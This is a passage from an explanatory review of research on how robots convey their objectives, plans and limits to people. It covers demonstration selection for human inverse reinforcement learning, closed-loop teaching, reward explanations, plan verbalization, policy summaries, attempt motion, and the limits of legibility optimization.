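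People who saw demonstrations from the best approximate model, which eliminates weights by Euclidean distance, scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). This comparison somewhat favors the approximate model, because the researchers had picked it as the best of five on the same data. Most of the other approximate models did not do much better than the exact one. The approximate models showed longer sequences, but the number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03).

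To test whether choosing the examples helped at all, the researchers showed 33 more people eight random environments, like those a passenger might happen to encounter on the road. They generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with median informativeness, so that an unusually good or bad draw would not decide the result. People who saw the best approximate model's examples scored higher than this group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The exact model's single example seemed to work worse than the random ones.

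### Seeing one strategy can be worse than seeing neither

People did well on test questions about a strategy they had seen an example of. Those who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. For instance, people who had watched the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front.

None of the learner models can produce this mistake. The true weights always predict exactly the path the car took, so the distance between the predicted and actual paths is zero, and a true example can only raise the belief in those weights or leave it unchanged. People must therefore have been doing something else, at least in part. They may first decide which strategy the car favors in a given kind of situation and then think about the details. They may also learn what the car does without inferring any weights, or consider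 features that are not in the model.

The researchers counted how many examples each group had seen of the strategy in question. If a group had seen none, they counted examples of the opposite strategy as negative. This count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), but the researchers devised the measure after noticing the pattern in the same data.

They then changed how the robot chose its demonstrations. Once no further example noticeably raised the modeled learner's belief, the robot added examples of any strategy it had not yet shown. Another 63 people, of whom 53 passed the attention check, saw either these demonstrations or a random set with one example of each strategy.

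| Comparison of people's scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model against exact model | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model against random examples | 0.23 |
| Random examples covering all strategies against random examples | 0.159 |
| Best approximate model covering all strategies against random examples | 0.049 |

Only the combination of a learner model and full coverage beat random examples, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and a correction would probably have raised the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also favored the coverage method, because its six questions tested each strategy in the three kinds of situation once. People who had seen every strategy may have recognized the tested ones without understanding the trade-offs behind them. All participants learned about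 the same car, so the study does not show whether the method would work for a very cautious one.

In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues concluded that their original models did not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples, and proposed a stronger one. The coverage result suggests another reason for the delivery robot to give its second demonstration. A person who had seen only the two-step detour might conclude that the robot always avoids mud. Seeing it walk straight through would correct this mistake, even if the person never worked out that avoiding a crossing is worth at most four extra steps.

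## How well people learn a robot's objective from demonstrations

In the driving study, people only had to pick the right path from four. In a series of studies with simulated robots, Lee, Admoni and Simmons gave people the harder task of drawing the whole path a robot would take in a new situation. In a doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) lists the engineers who certify self-driving cars among the people who need to understand robots this well.

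The series began with *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), in which a robot showed people demonstrations in order, each ruling out more reward functions than the one before. Among equally informative scenes, the robot chose uncluttered ones that resembled the previous scene. Choosing scenes for simplicity and visible patterns improved people's performance, but ordering the demonstrations did not significantly improve it.

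### Demonstrations that differ from what people expect

In 2022, Lee and colleagues tested their method of choosing demonstrations that differ from what a person would expect. For each sampled set of weights $\hat\theta$ that the person might believe, the robot compares its own path $\xi^*$ with the path $\xi_{\hat\theta}$ that the person would then predict:

$$\theta^\top \left(\phi(\xi^*) - \phi(\xi_{\hat\theta})\right) \ge 0$$

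This is the familiar inequality for the mud, with the expected path as the alternative. If the two paths are the same, the difference is zero and the inequality rules nothing out.

Suppose a person has seen the delivery robot make a two-step detour around one patch of mud. They know that $m$, the number of steps that avoiding one crossing is worth, is at least 2, which leaves 27 degrees of the circle of possible weights. The robot samples three beliefs the person might hold, with $m$ at 2.5, 5 and 12, and can show one of two scenes. In the first, avoiding the mud takes four extra steps. A person who believes 5 or 12 would expect the robot to make the detour, so if they saw it walk through the mud, they would learn that $m$ is at most 4, and 13 degrees would remain. In the second, avoiding the mud takes ten extra steps. Only a person who believes 12 would be surprised to see the robot walk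 through the mud, which would show that $m$ is at most 10 and leave 21 degrees.

The robot picks the scene that shrinks the range of beliefs by the largest factor, here the one with the four-step detour. It then samples again from the narrower range and repeats this until no demonstration would narrow it further. If all the sampled beliefs had been below 4, the four-step scene would not have been surprising under any of them, and the robot would have given it no value.

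The same reasoning can be used to measure how hard a test is. The smaller the share of the person's possible beliefs that lead to the right prediction, the harder the test. A person who knows only that mud and steps both lower the reward is left with a 90-degree range of possible weights. About 94 percent of that range leads to the correct prediction that the robot will refuse a ten-step detour around one patch of mud, so this test is easy. Only 23 percent leads to the correct prediction that it will take an eight-step detour to avoid three mud crossings.

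### Gains on hard tests and losses on easy ones

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and excluded four for unusually poor performance. Each person learned about the delivery robot, a robot that was penalized for crossing two kinds of tile, and a robot that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step. All three were simulated. The researchers replaced the mud and other objects with abstract shapes so that people could not rely on what they already knew about mud. They told participants which features mattered but not how much. After five or seven demonstrations of a robot, participants drew the path it would take in six new scenes, and a path counted as correct only if it was optimal.

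People got 86 percent of the easy tests right, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. They were also less confident on the harder tests. The difficulty measure therefore predicts which situations people will misjudge, but this is only weak evidence that people infer reward weights. When only a narrow range of weights produces the robot's path, other paths often score nearly as well, so the scene could be hard to judge even for someone who reasons in a completely different way.

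Choosing demonstrations based on people's expectations had mixed results. On hard tests, people who saw these demonstrations were right 44 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people taught by the 2021 method (p = 0.048). On easy tests, they were right 83 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent. The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.49). The new demonstrations also took more mental effort, and people replayed them slightly more often.

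Both methods had narrowed the possible weights equally by the end, so an ideal learner would have learned the same from either. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. The results for the four groups support this. Half the participants in each condition saw the features introduced gradually, for example mud and steps first, then charging and steps, then all three together.

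| How the robot chose demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct | All tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people's expectations | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| By people's expectations | All at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| 2021 method | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| 2021 method | All at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |

The loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw all the features at once. That group would have needed fewer demonstrations than the others if shown the most informative ones, so in two of the tasks the researchers deliberately used less informative ones to keep the number equal. Even so, the steps between demonstrations may have been too large. The group that saw the features gradually avoided the loss but reported the most mental effort, and its small lead across all tests was not significant. Gradual introduction on its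 own had no significant effect, perhaps because each task had only three features.

### Testing people while they learn

In the 2022 study, the robot chose all its demonstrations in advance, assuming that each would teach what it was meant to. It would show the third demonstration even to a person who had missed the point of the second. Lee and colleagues' 2024 closed-loop method tests the person during the teaching, which requires a model of the person's beliefs that allows for mistakes. An exact model rules out every $m$ below 2 after the two-step detour. If the person then draws a path straight through the mud in a similar scene, none of the remaining values of $m$ can explain it.

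The researchers therefore used a particle filter, which represents what the person might believe as a large collection of possible weights, called particles, each with a probability. After a demonstration, the filter multiplies each particle's probability by a factor that is the same for all particles that fit the demonstration and shrinks exponentially for the others as their distance from fitting grows. After the two-step detour, a particle with $m = 1.9$ stays nearly as probable as one with $m = 3$, while one with $m = 0.5$ loses much more probability. A wrong answer on a test shifts probability back toward the beliefs that would produce that answer. Occasionally, the filter replaces improbable particles with new ones near the probable ones, and it resets if the evidence conflicts too strongly.

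The teaching proceeds in lessons, such as one on the upper and lower limits of the cost of mud:

1. The robot gives demonstrations that each add one piece of information.
2. The person predicts the robot's path in a new scene, which looks different from the demonstrations and contains distracting clutter.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person sees the correct path next to their own. The robot then gives a simple demonstration aimed at the mistake, followed by another test.
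4. If that answer is also wrong, the person gets only tests and corrections until they answer correctly.

The last step relies on the testing effect, a finding in education research that people learn from taking tests as well as from studying.

In an online study, Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of teaching, with 68 people in each group after two exclusions. The "open loop" group saw only demonstrations, which the robot had chosen in advance with the 2022 method. The "partial loop" group also took tests and saw corrections. The "full loop" group got all of this plus extra demonstrations and tests. The median total of demonstrations and tests was the same for all groups, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot.

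The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward a person's predicted path earns than the best path. Average regret was 0.42 with the open loop, 0.29 with the partial loop and 0.24 with the full loop. The paper's headline figure, a 43 percent reduction in regret, compares the full loop with the open loop (p = 0.027). The open loop was a carefully chosen series of demonstrations without tests, which is harder to beat than random examples or no teaching. The partial loop did not differ significantly from either of the others.

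Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. That task is harder because fetching the skateboard helps only if it is close enough and the remaining trip is long enough.

The study does not show how much the particle filter contributed, because people in the full loop also practiced the task the researchers later tested, while people in the open loop took no tests during learning. A fourth group could have separated the effect of the filter from that of practice if it had received as many tests and extra demonstrations as the full loop, with the demonstrations chosen without a model of the person's beliefs.

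People did not seem to notice the improvement, as their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly among the three groups. On the skateboard task, people found the partial loop less usable than the open loop, and several asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Being told about a mistake without further teaching may be frustrating.

### Teaching several people at once

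It is harder for a robot to adapt its teaching to a team than to one person. Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed combining the robot's estimates of what each member knows into a model of the whole team. Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robot Minds*, developed the idea and tested it in simulation. Their example is an emergency team that has to learn quickly how a delivery robot will behave in the rubble after an earthquake.

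They describe a team's knowledge by its common belief, which is what all members agree on, and its joint belief, which includes whatever at least one member believes. If one person's answers imply that $m$ is between 2 and 4, and another's that it is between 3 and 6, the common belief is 3 to 4 and the joint belief is 2 to 6. The robot tries to contradict expectations drawn from one of these ranges, or from the beliefs of the member who knows the least or the most. Everyone sees the same demonstrations and takes the same tests, and the robot moves to the next lesson only when all members have learned the current one.

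The researchers simulated 300 teams of three, with different mixes of novices and proficient learners. They based the learners' abilities on data from people in an earlier study. Teaching a team together took an average of 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and corrections, while teaching the members one after another took 17.1, or less than six rounds per person. Group teaching therefore saves the robot time but takes more of each member's time. The teams' final knowledge was similar either way.

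The four group strategies varied in whose beliefs the robot used, but they did not differ significantly in teaching time or in the team's final knowledge. However, all-novice teams learned more when the robot focused on one member's beliefs, and all-proficient teams learned more when it used a team belief. Mixed teams showed similar but nonsignificant trends.

These results depend heavily on the simulated learners, which update their beliefs with nearly the same particle filter that the robot uses to model them. People could depart from that model in many ways. Jayaraman and colleagues also left out people explaining things to each other, which might make a group lesson much more effective.

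### Inferring rewards or copying behavior

All these methods assume that people learn by inverse reinforcement learning. A person could also learn by imitation, expecting the robot to do what it did in the most similar scene they remember. Suppose someone has seen the delivery robot take the two-step detour and refuse the four-step one, and must predict whether it will take an eight-step detour to avoid three crossings. Someone reasoning about rewards would weigh eight steps against three crossings. An imitator might remember that the robot refused the four-step detour and wrongly expect it to refuse this one too.

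A learner who infers the robot's rewards benefits from scenes where the robot chooses between nearly equal options, even if such scenes are rare. A learner who imitates the robot needs examples that resemble the situations they will meet later. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared examples chosen for each kind of learner. In some simulated tasks, one set of examples served both. In others, a learning program could reconstruct the robot's behavior well only from examples chosen for its own way of learning.

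Asking people how they reached their predictions is one way to find out which kind of learner they are. Rithika Narayan did this in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis written in 2025 and posted online in August 2026, mainly to test two classroom techniques. Narayan split 39 participants into three groups and used the teaching sequence and partial loop from the 2024 study. One group only predicted the robot's path in each test, and another also explained its predictions. The third saw a wrong path, usually the most common mistake from the earlier study, and had to explain what was wrong with it before giving the right one. Participants took a test right after the teaching, and 30 of them took another 24 to 36 hours later.

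Changes in scores between the first test and the later one did not differ significantly among the groups, either in correct answers (p = 0.590) or in regret (p = 0.234), and the data supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. Narayan still suggests in the abstract that explaining one's reasoning and seeing wrong paths help people remember the robot's policy. The two groups that used these techniques did give more correct answers on the later test than on the first, while the group that only predicted gave fewer. Only eight to 12 people per group took the later test, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 per group and perhaps 40.

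The explanations themselves may be more useful. Two coders sorted 363 of them by the kind of reasoning they expressed, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Narayan then classified each of the 25 people who had given explanations by the kind they gave most often:

- Fifteen mostly reasoned about rewards, for instance by saying that a detour to a charging station was not worth the extra distance.
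- Four mostly restated the task, such as bringing the object to its destination.
- Three mostly said how confident or confused they were.
- Two mostly referred to earlier examples. One such explanation was "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously".
- One fit none of these categories.

People who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot's behavior better than the others. With only two imitators, this comparison provides little evidence about imitation. It is also unclear whether reasoning about rewards helped people predict the robot or whether people who understood the robot found it easier to talk about rewards.

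The thesis treats these explanations as support for modeling people as inverse reinforcement learners. The explanations show that many people think about trade-offs, at least when asked to justify a prediction. But a person can say that a detour is "not worth it" without tracking a range of possible weights or narrowing that range as the inequalities require. The people in Huang and colleagues' study who expected the car always to merge in front seem to have copied a strategy. People may well do both, reasoning about trade-offs when they are visible and relying on remembered examples when they are not.

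### Learning from someone who is trying to teach

People also learn differently when a demonstrator wants to teach them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people move a circle across a small grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or deducted two points per step. Participants knew which colors were safe. Half only did the task, while the other half also had to show the safe colors to a partner, who would use them on a different grid.

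People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it wandered across several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colors. Ho and colleagues model this by assuming that a demonstrator prefers a path $\xi$ the more it would make an observer believe in the true reward function $\theta$:

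$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid \theta) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(\theta \mid \xi)^\alpha$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the demonstrator pick the most informative path more consistently. Legible motion uses the same idea, but with a goal instead of a reward function. In a simpler experiment with three possible goals, people who were showing the goal also chose the less ambiguous route more often.

An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that a demonstrator is only doing the task, still learned the tile values better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. Detours over safe tiles lost no points, so demonstrators could add information without acting against the reward function. Exaggeration can teach an observer the wrong weights when it does go against the reward function. For example, if a delivery robot wasted steps by wandering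 across dry ground, an observer might conclude that its objective did not penalize extra steps.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed the recorded paths to new observers and asked them which colors were safe. They told only some observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them this. They did so for both kinds of path, so some people believed they were being taught when the demonstrator had only been doing the task.

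Paths designed to show the colors raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5. Knowing about the intention to teach raised them by a factor of 1.14, a small and barely significant effect. An observer who would otherwise be right 70 percent of the time would be right about 78 percent of the time with the first effect and about 73 percent with the second. Observers who believed that someone was teaching them were also about 3.6 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

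A longer account of this work, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes a literal observer, who assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, from a pragmatic observer, who asks why a teacher would have chosen this path. Pragmatic observers can draw stronger conclusions, but only if they are right about the teacher's intentions. In the experiment, however, the benefit to observers of being told that the demonstrator was teaching did not depend significantly on whether this was true. Being told this may have helped partly by making people pay closer attention.

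The distinction also matters for imitation, where copying an action can depend on what the learner thinks the action was for. Ho and colleagues reexamine an experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely in which infants watched an adult switch on a light with their head. When the adult first called the infant by name and made eye contact, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free than if they had been holding a blanket. Without that contact, the researchers detected no such difference. In Ho and colleagues' model, an infant who recognizes a demonstration infers from the free hands that using the head matters, and from the occupied hands that only the light does.

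## Showing, telling and admitting limits

A robot can let people infer its objective from demonstrations, or it can state the objective directly. The delivery robot's demonstrations only narrowed down $m$, the number of steps that avoiding one mud crossing is worth. A single sentence could give the exact figure, if people believed it. People may also want to know other things, such as what the robot will do in the next minute, how good it is at its job, or what it cannot do. Researchers have tried different methods for these purposes.

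| Method | Example | What it mainly conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Reward explanation | "Avoiding one mud crossing is worth three steps" | The objective |
| Plan verbalization | "I will leave by the bottom door" | The plan |
| Selected moments of a policy | Clips of a car steering around slower traffic | Competence, and sometimes a limit |
| Attempt motion | An arm raises its elbow while its hand stays on a cup too heavy to lift | The goal and a limit |

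### Stating the reward function

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared several ways of explaining a reward function to people. Their experimental plan, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), covers direct and partial statements of the reward function, abstractions that group features, demonstrations, and summaries of the robot's policy.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that direct statements worked well whether the reward function had few features or many, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher mental workload. Of the remaining methods, abstractions best supported understanding. When the reward function had many features, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and more favorable ratings.

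A self-driving car could use an abstraction that groups acceleration, changes of speed and turning under "comfort", and tell its passenger that safety counts twice as much as comfort. The passenger will remember this easily but won't know whether the car favors braking or swerving. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, found this trade-off in two settings. People's workload rose as explanations became more complex, and their understanding fell as explanations left out more information. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) adds that the right abstraction depends on the setting and the user. For instance, a passenger who gets carsick may want to hear about turning separately.

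Someone who knows the weights may still be unable to predict the robot's behavior. Sanneman's thesis analyzes several measures of how well a person's idea of a reward function matches a robot's, and finds two components: whether the person has the right features and weights, and whether they would derive the same behavior from them. A person who knows that $m$ is 3 still has to find the possible routes, count the steps and crossings on each, and compare the totals. Demonstrations show the result of that planning directly, but only for the scenes they include.

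A robot can also explain a single decision in terms of its objective. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 124 people and a program that played a simple strategy game. Some participants saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the program expected from each possible action. Others saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the program's choice. Only people who saw both understood the program significantly better than people who saw neither. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses explanations of this kind to prompt people to correct a robot's objective, rather than to convey an objective the robot already has.

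### Saying what comes next

People in physical contact with a robot usually need to know its plan more than its reward weights. In *CoRI*, Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns a robot's planned motion into speech. It divides the motion wherever the gripper opens or closes, the robot starts or stops pressing on something, or the hand pauses for more than two seconds. It then draws each part of the path on the robot's camera image, using color to show speed and force. A vision-language model interprets each drawing, and a language model turns that interpretation into one sentence. The robot starts saying each sentence slightly before the movement it describes.

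Sixteen people experienced simulated bathing with a dry washcloth, simulated shaving with a plastic shaver head, and feeding. Each completed 18 trials, with two motions per task under three conditions: CoRI's sentences, a script that named only the body part the robot was moving toward, and silence. Participants said they understood the robot's next actions better with CoRI than with either alternative. They also rated CoRI's communication above the script's on every question, with the largest differences in how well it conveyed the robot's intention and what the person should do.

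Those ratings measure how well people felt they understood the robot, and the script was a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues also checked the sentences against full descriptions they wrote of each movement, using a language model to estimate the probability that each sentence followed from the description. CoRI's average was 0.95 for all three tasks, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 for the script. Trust and comfort matter a good deal when a robot is holding a razor, but the researchers did not measure either.

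CoRI gets the speed and force of a movement from the robot's motion plan, but it isn't given the task, so its models infer the purpose from the plan and the camera image. When the robot announces that it will wash someone's arm, the stated purpose is therefore a guess, usually a good one, rather than a report of the objective that produced the motion.

A robot with a long plan also has to decide which parts to mention. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose the actions that most help a listener identify the real plan $\pi_R$. They score a statement $o$ by

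$$\log P(o \mid \pi_R) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[P(o \mid \pi)\right]$$

The first term measures how well the statement fits the real plan, and the second measures how well it fits, on average, all the plans the listener considers possible. If there are three equally likely plans and the robot mentions an action that belongs to all of them, the listener's belief in the real plan stays at one third. It rises to one half if the action belongs to the real plan and one other, and to certainty if it belongs only to the real one. As with legible motion, the robot picks a statement that fits the alternatives badly. A false statement scores minus infinity, because the modeled listener would rule out the real plan.

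Persiani and Hellström gave ten people 12 scenarios in which a warehouse robot would collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read a growing list of the robot's planned actions and, after each addition, chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. When the most informative actions came first, 85 percent of their answers were correct after they had read a fifth of the plan, usually two actions. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the list began with the last action, and almost all of it when the list followed the order of the plan.

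The difference from plan order was clear even with so few people (p = 0.0014). A simple explanation is that the robot began by naming the objects and the door, which together were its goal. Stating the goal outright might have worked just as well, but the study did not test this. Plan order is also useful, since someone standing in the corridor may care more about where the robot is going next than about which door it will eventually use.

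### Reasons that people doubted

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) had 151 people carry a table out of a room with the robot HERB in an online simulation. The pair could turn the table so that HERB faced toward the door or away from it. Facing the door was better because HERB's sensors point forward. Participants didn't know this, and the researchers started the table at an angle that made the worse option look closer. If a participant and HERB tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it did not move.

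One version of the robot HERB could only turn the table its own way. Another could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". A third could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". All three gave in to people who seemed unlikely to change their minds.

Sixty percent of participants switched to the better direction when HERB said nothing, 79 percent when it could claim to know best, and 100 percent when it could give a command. The difference between 60 and 79 percent was not significant. Some people in the two speaking conditions switched after the first disagreement and never heard HERB speak, so the percentages do not measure the effect of the words alone.

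Many people who heard HERB's claim doubted it. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether the robot "was programmed to oppose me". Trust ratings were equivalent, to within half a point on a five-point scale, whether HERB gave commands or stayed silent. The researchers could not show the same equivalence for the claim, but this is weaker evidence than a drop in trust would be. In a follow-up with 52 people, HERB made the claim without "I think". Ninety percent switched, which was not significantly more than before, and people still had doubts.

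Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that participants were skeptical because they had no way to check HERB's claim. By contrast, they note, people in an earlier driving study drove better when the car gave a reason they could see for themselves, such as an obstacle ahead. HERB's claim was also hardly a reason. The robot could have said that its forward camera can't see the door when it faces away, and the researchers propose testing explanations of that kind. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unexplained claims of competence than about reasons in general.

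HERB can say that it knows the best way even when it doesn't, but carrying a table through a door without hitting the frame proves that it can do so, at least on that occasion. Behavior can also rule out objectives, as the delivery robot's walk through the mud ruled out any $m$ above 4.

Both proofs are narrow. People can't learn from one clean exit why HERB turned the table that way or whether it will manage the next door, and the conclusion about $m$ holds only if the robot is behaving as it normally would. A statement covers many more situations, and people can test it against the robot's behavior. Someone who hears that $m$ is 3 can give the delivery robot a choice between three mud crossings and an eight-step detour. If the robot walks through the mud, either the statement was false or the robot made a mistake. If it takes the detour, its choice is consistent with the statement, but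 also with any other value of $m$ above 2.67.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also point out that when a pair will do the task repeatedly, the robot might do better to go along with the person's choice at first. The person would then see the robot fail to find the exit. One run would go badly, but the person would not have to rely on what the robot says about its limits.

### Choosing which moments to show

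People can't watch a robot in every situation before they decide whether to rely on it, so researchers have looked for ways to pick out the moments when the choice of action matters most. They use $Q(s,a)$, a robot's or program's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continues as usual.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure a situation's importance by the gap between the best and worst actions:

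$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average by more than a threshold. For example, a car might have four options. In one situation, three are fine and the fourth causes a crash, with values of 10, 9, 9 and −50. In another, only one option avoids a crash, with values of 10, −50, −50 and −50. The gap between best and worst is 60 in both, but the best option beats the average by 15.5 in the first situation and by 45 in the second.

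Amir and Amir tested their method, HIGHLIGHTS, on Ms. Pac-Man programs of varying skill. They summarized each program's play in five short clips, taken from the most important moments, random moments or the start of play. Participants watched summaries of different programs and chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better player significantly more often after watching the important moments, and found those summaries more helpful. They did better still with a variant that avoids showing similar clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which develops written summaries of a program's behavior, still used HIGHLIGHTS as its baseline.

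People can pick the better player by judging competence, without knowing how the program weighs one reward against another. The clips give some indication of the objective, because the program's own reward estimates determine which moments count as important. But the same estimates can leave out a problem. A car that has not learned to stop at red lights estimates similar rewards for stopping and driving on, so its summary may never include a red light, and the viewer has to notice the omission.

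People were not very good at this in the first of two experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which 72 people judged programs that played the video game Pong. The researchers made up the sets of critical moments themselves so that each contained at most one kind of error. Trust fell sharply when people saw a program make a wrong move. It did not fall significantly when the set left out an important kind of moment or included an unimportant one, although people in those groups were slightly more inclined to take control (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Even after seeing a program play correctly in a similar position, almost half the participants would have taken control.

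In the main experiment, 60 people judged two neural networks that steered a car on a simulated highway. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Each participant saw both networks in ten critical moments, in random moments, or in one minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

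Only the people who had seen critical moments took control significantly more often from the worse network (p = 0.001). They also reported more trust in the better network, but the difference was not significant. They were less likely than the other groups to take control from either network in situations that called for a particular action. Huang and colleagues count this as a benefit, since needless interventions waste a robot's abilities. But the worse network failed in at least two of those situations, so some of the added trust may have been misplaced.

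Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also demanding for viewers. Viewers have to know the task well and guess from ten examples what else the robot would consider critical. The researchers leave open whether people should trust a robot that performs well but treats the wrong moments as critical. They suspect not, because such a robot has probably misunderstood the task and may fail in unfamiliar situations.

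### Showing what the robot cannot do

A robot that has already determined that it cannot do a task can show this through its motion. If an arm grips a cup that is too heavy and stops, an onlooker may not know what it was trying to do or why it stopped. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) have the robot keep its hand on the cup and move the rest of its body the way the hand would have moved if it could lift the cup.

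Suppose the hand is stuck at $x_f$ and should have reached $x_d$. The robot looks for a smooth motion that makes the following sum as large as possible, where $\Delta_b$ is the movement of a body point $b$, such as the elbow or shoulder, and $\theta_b$ is the angle between that movement and the one the hand should have made:

$$\sum_b \|\Delta_b\|\,\|x_d - x_f\|\,(\cos\theta_b)^k$$

The exponent $k$ sets how much a movement's direction matters compared with its size. With $k = 1$, raising the elbow 14 cm at an angle of 45 degrees scores about the same as raising it 10 cm straight up. With $k = 3$, the value used in the user studies, the diagonal movement scores only about half as much as the vertical one. Kwon and colleagues also tried having the robot copy the joint movements of a successful lift, but this lowered the elbow, which does not look like lifting.

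In preliminary studies, people found the motion clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned more slowly, and repeated this three times. In the main study, 120 people watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the attempt motion, and half saw the robot repeatedly reach for the object and back away. With the attempt motion, 95 percent ranked the correct goal first among four, compared with 60 percent for the repeated reach. The gain was largest for pushing a shelf, because a hand could be resting on a shelf for many reasons. People who saw the attempt motion also ranked the true cause of the failure higher, on average about second out of five instead of third.

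All the participants then compared the two robots. They rated the one that made the attempt motion as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to help it and work with it again. Both robots had failed at the same task, so the higher ratings cannot reflect greater ability. People seem to think better of a robot that makes a limit clear, at least when they have just watched another robot fail less clearly.

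Attempt motion works only when the robot has detected the problem and the problem is that its hand cannot go where it should. Kwon and colleagues note that a robot cannot use it to express trouble with grasping or perception. HERB had trouble perceiving the door, so it would have had to explain the problem in words or let its partner watch it miss the exit.

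## What happens when the model of the observer is wrong

A robot that plans legible motion cannot see what the person watching infers, so it can only maximize a legibility score based on its model of that person. The score is a proxy for what the designers want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it hard enough. An observer model can match people well on ordinary motions and still fail on the motion a planner picks, because the planner searches for the highest score and some motions score highly only because the model is wrong about them.

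In the earlier example with two goals, a hand reaching for goal B raised the modeled observer's belief in B to 0.76 by passing through (1.5, 2). If the hand passes through (10, 2) instead, the belief at that point is 0.88, but the path is nearly five times as long as the direct one. A person at the table would see the arm swing far to the side and probably wonder what was wrong with it.

### Exaggeration without a limit

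The squared-speed cost that Dragan and Srinivasa use removes the ceiling of 0.88 on that belief. If the hand has one unit of time left, the cheapest way to a goal at distance $d$ costs $d^2/2$. For a hand at $(x, y)$, with goal A at (−1, 4) and goal B at (1, 4), the difference between the two costs is

$$\frac{d_A^2 - d_B^2}{2} = 2x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(B \mid Q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

Each further unit the hand moves to the right multiplies the odds in favor of B by about 7.4, no matter how far out it already is. At (10, 2) the odds are about 485 million to one.

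The belief keeps rising with $x$, so gradient ascent pushes the path further to the right. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that this happens in two-goal scenes with their cost function. The gradient always points from the wrong goal toward the correct one, and it reaches zero only at infinity, where the cost of the motion is also infinite. The optimizer can therefore make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable while the legibility score keeps improving.

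### The trust region

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to let the robot optimize legibility only where they expect the observer model to hold. They call this area the trust region and define it by a maximum cost:

$$\max_\xi\ \text{Legibility}[\xi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C[\xi] \le C_{\max}$$

While the path's cost $C$ is below $C_{\max}$, the planner improves the path as before. Once the cost reaches the limit, the planner follows the gradient of $\text{Legibility} - \lambda C$ instead. It recalculates $\lambda$ at every step so that the penalty cancels any part of the change that would raise the cost, and a small correction keeps the cost at the limit. The path can still change shape, for instance by bending earlier and straightening out later, but its total cost cannot rise.

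In the two-goal example, suppose the robot may take a path at most 25 percent longer than the direct one. If the path consists of two straight segments, its halfway point can be as far out as about (2.1, 2), where the modeled belief in B is 0.80. That is 0.08 lower than the belief at (10, 2), which the robot could reach only by taking a far longer path.

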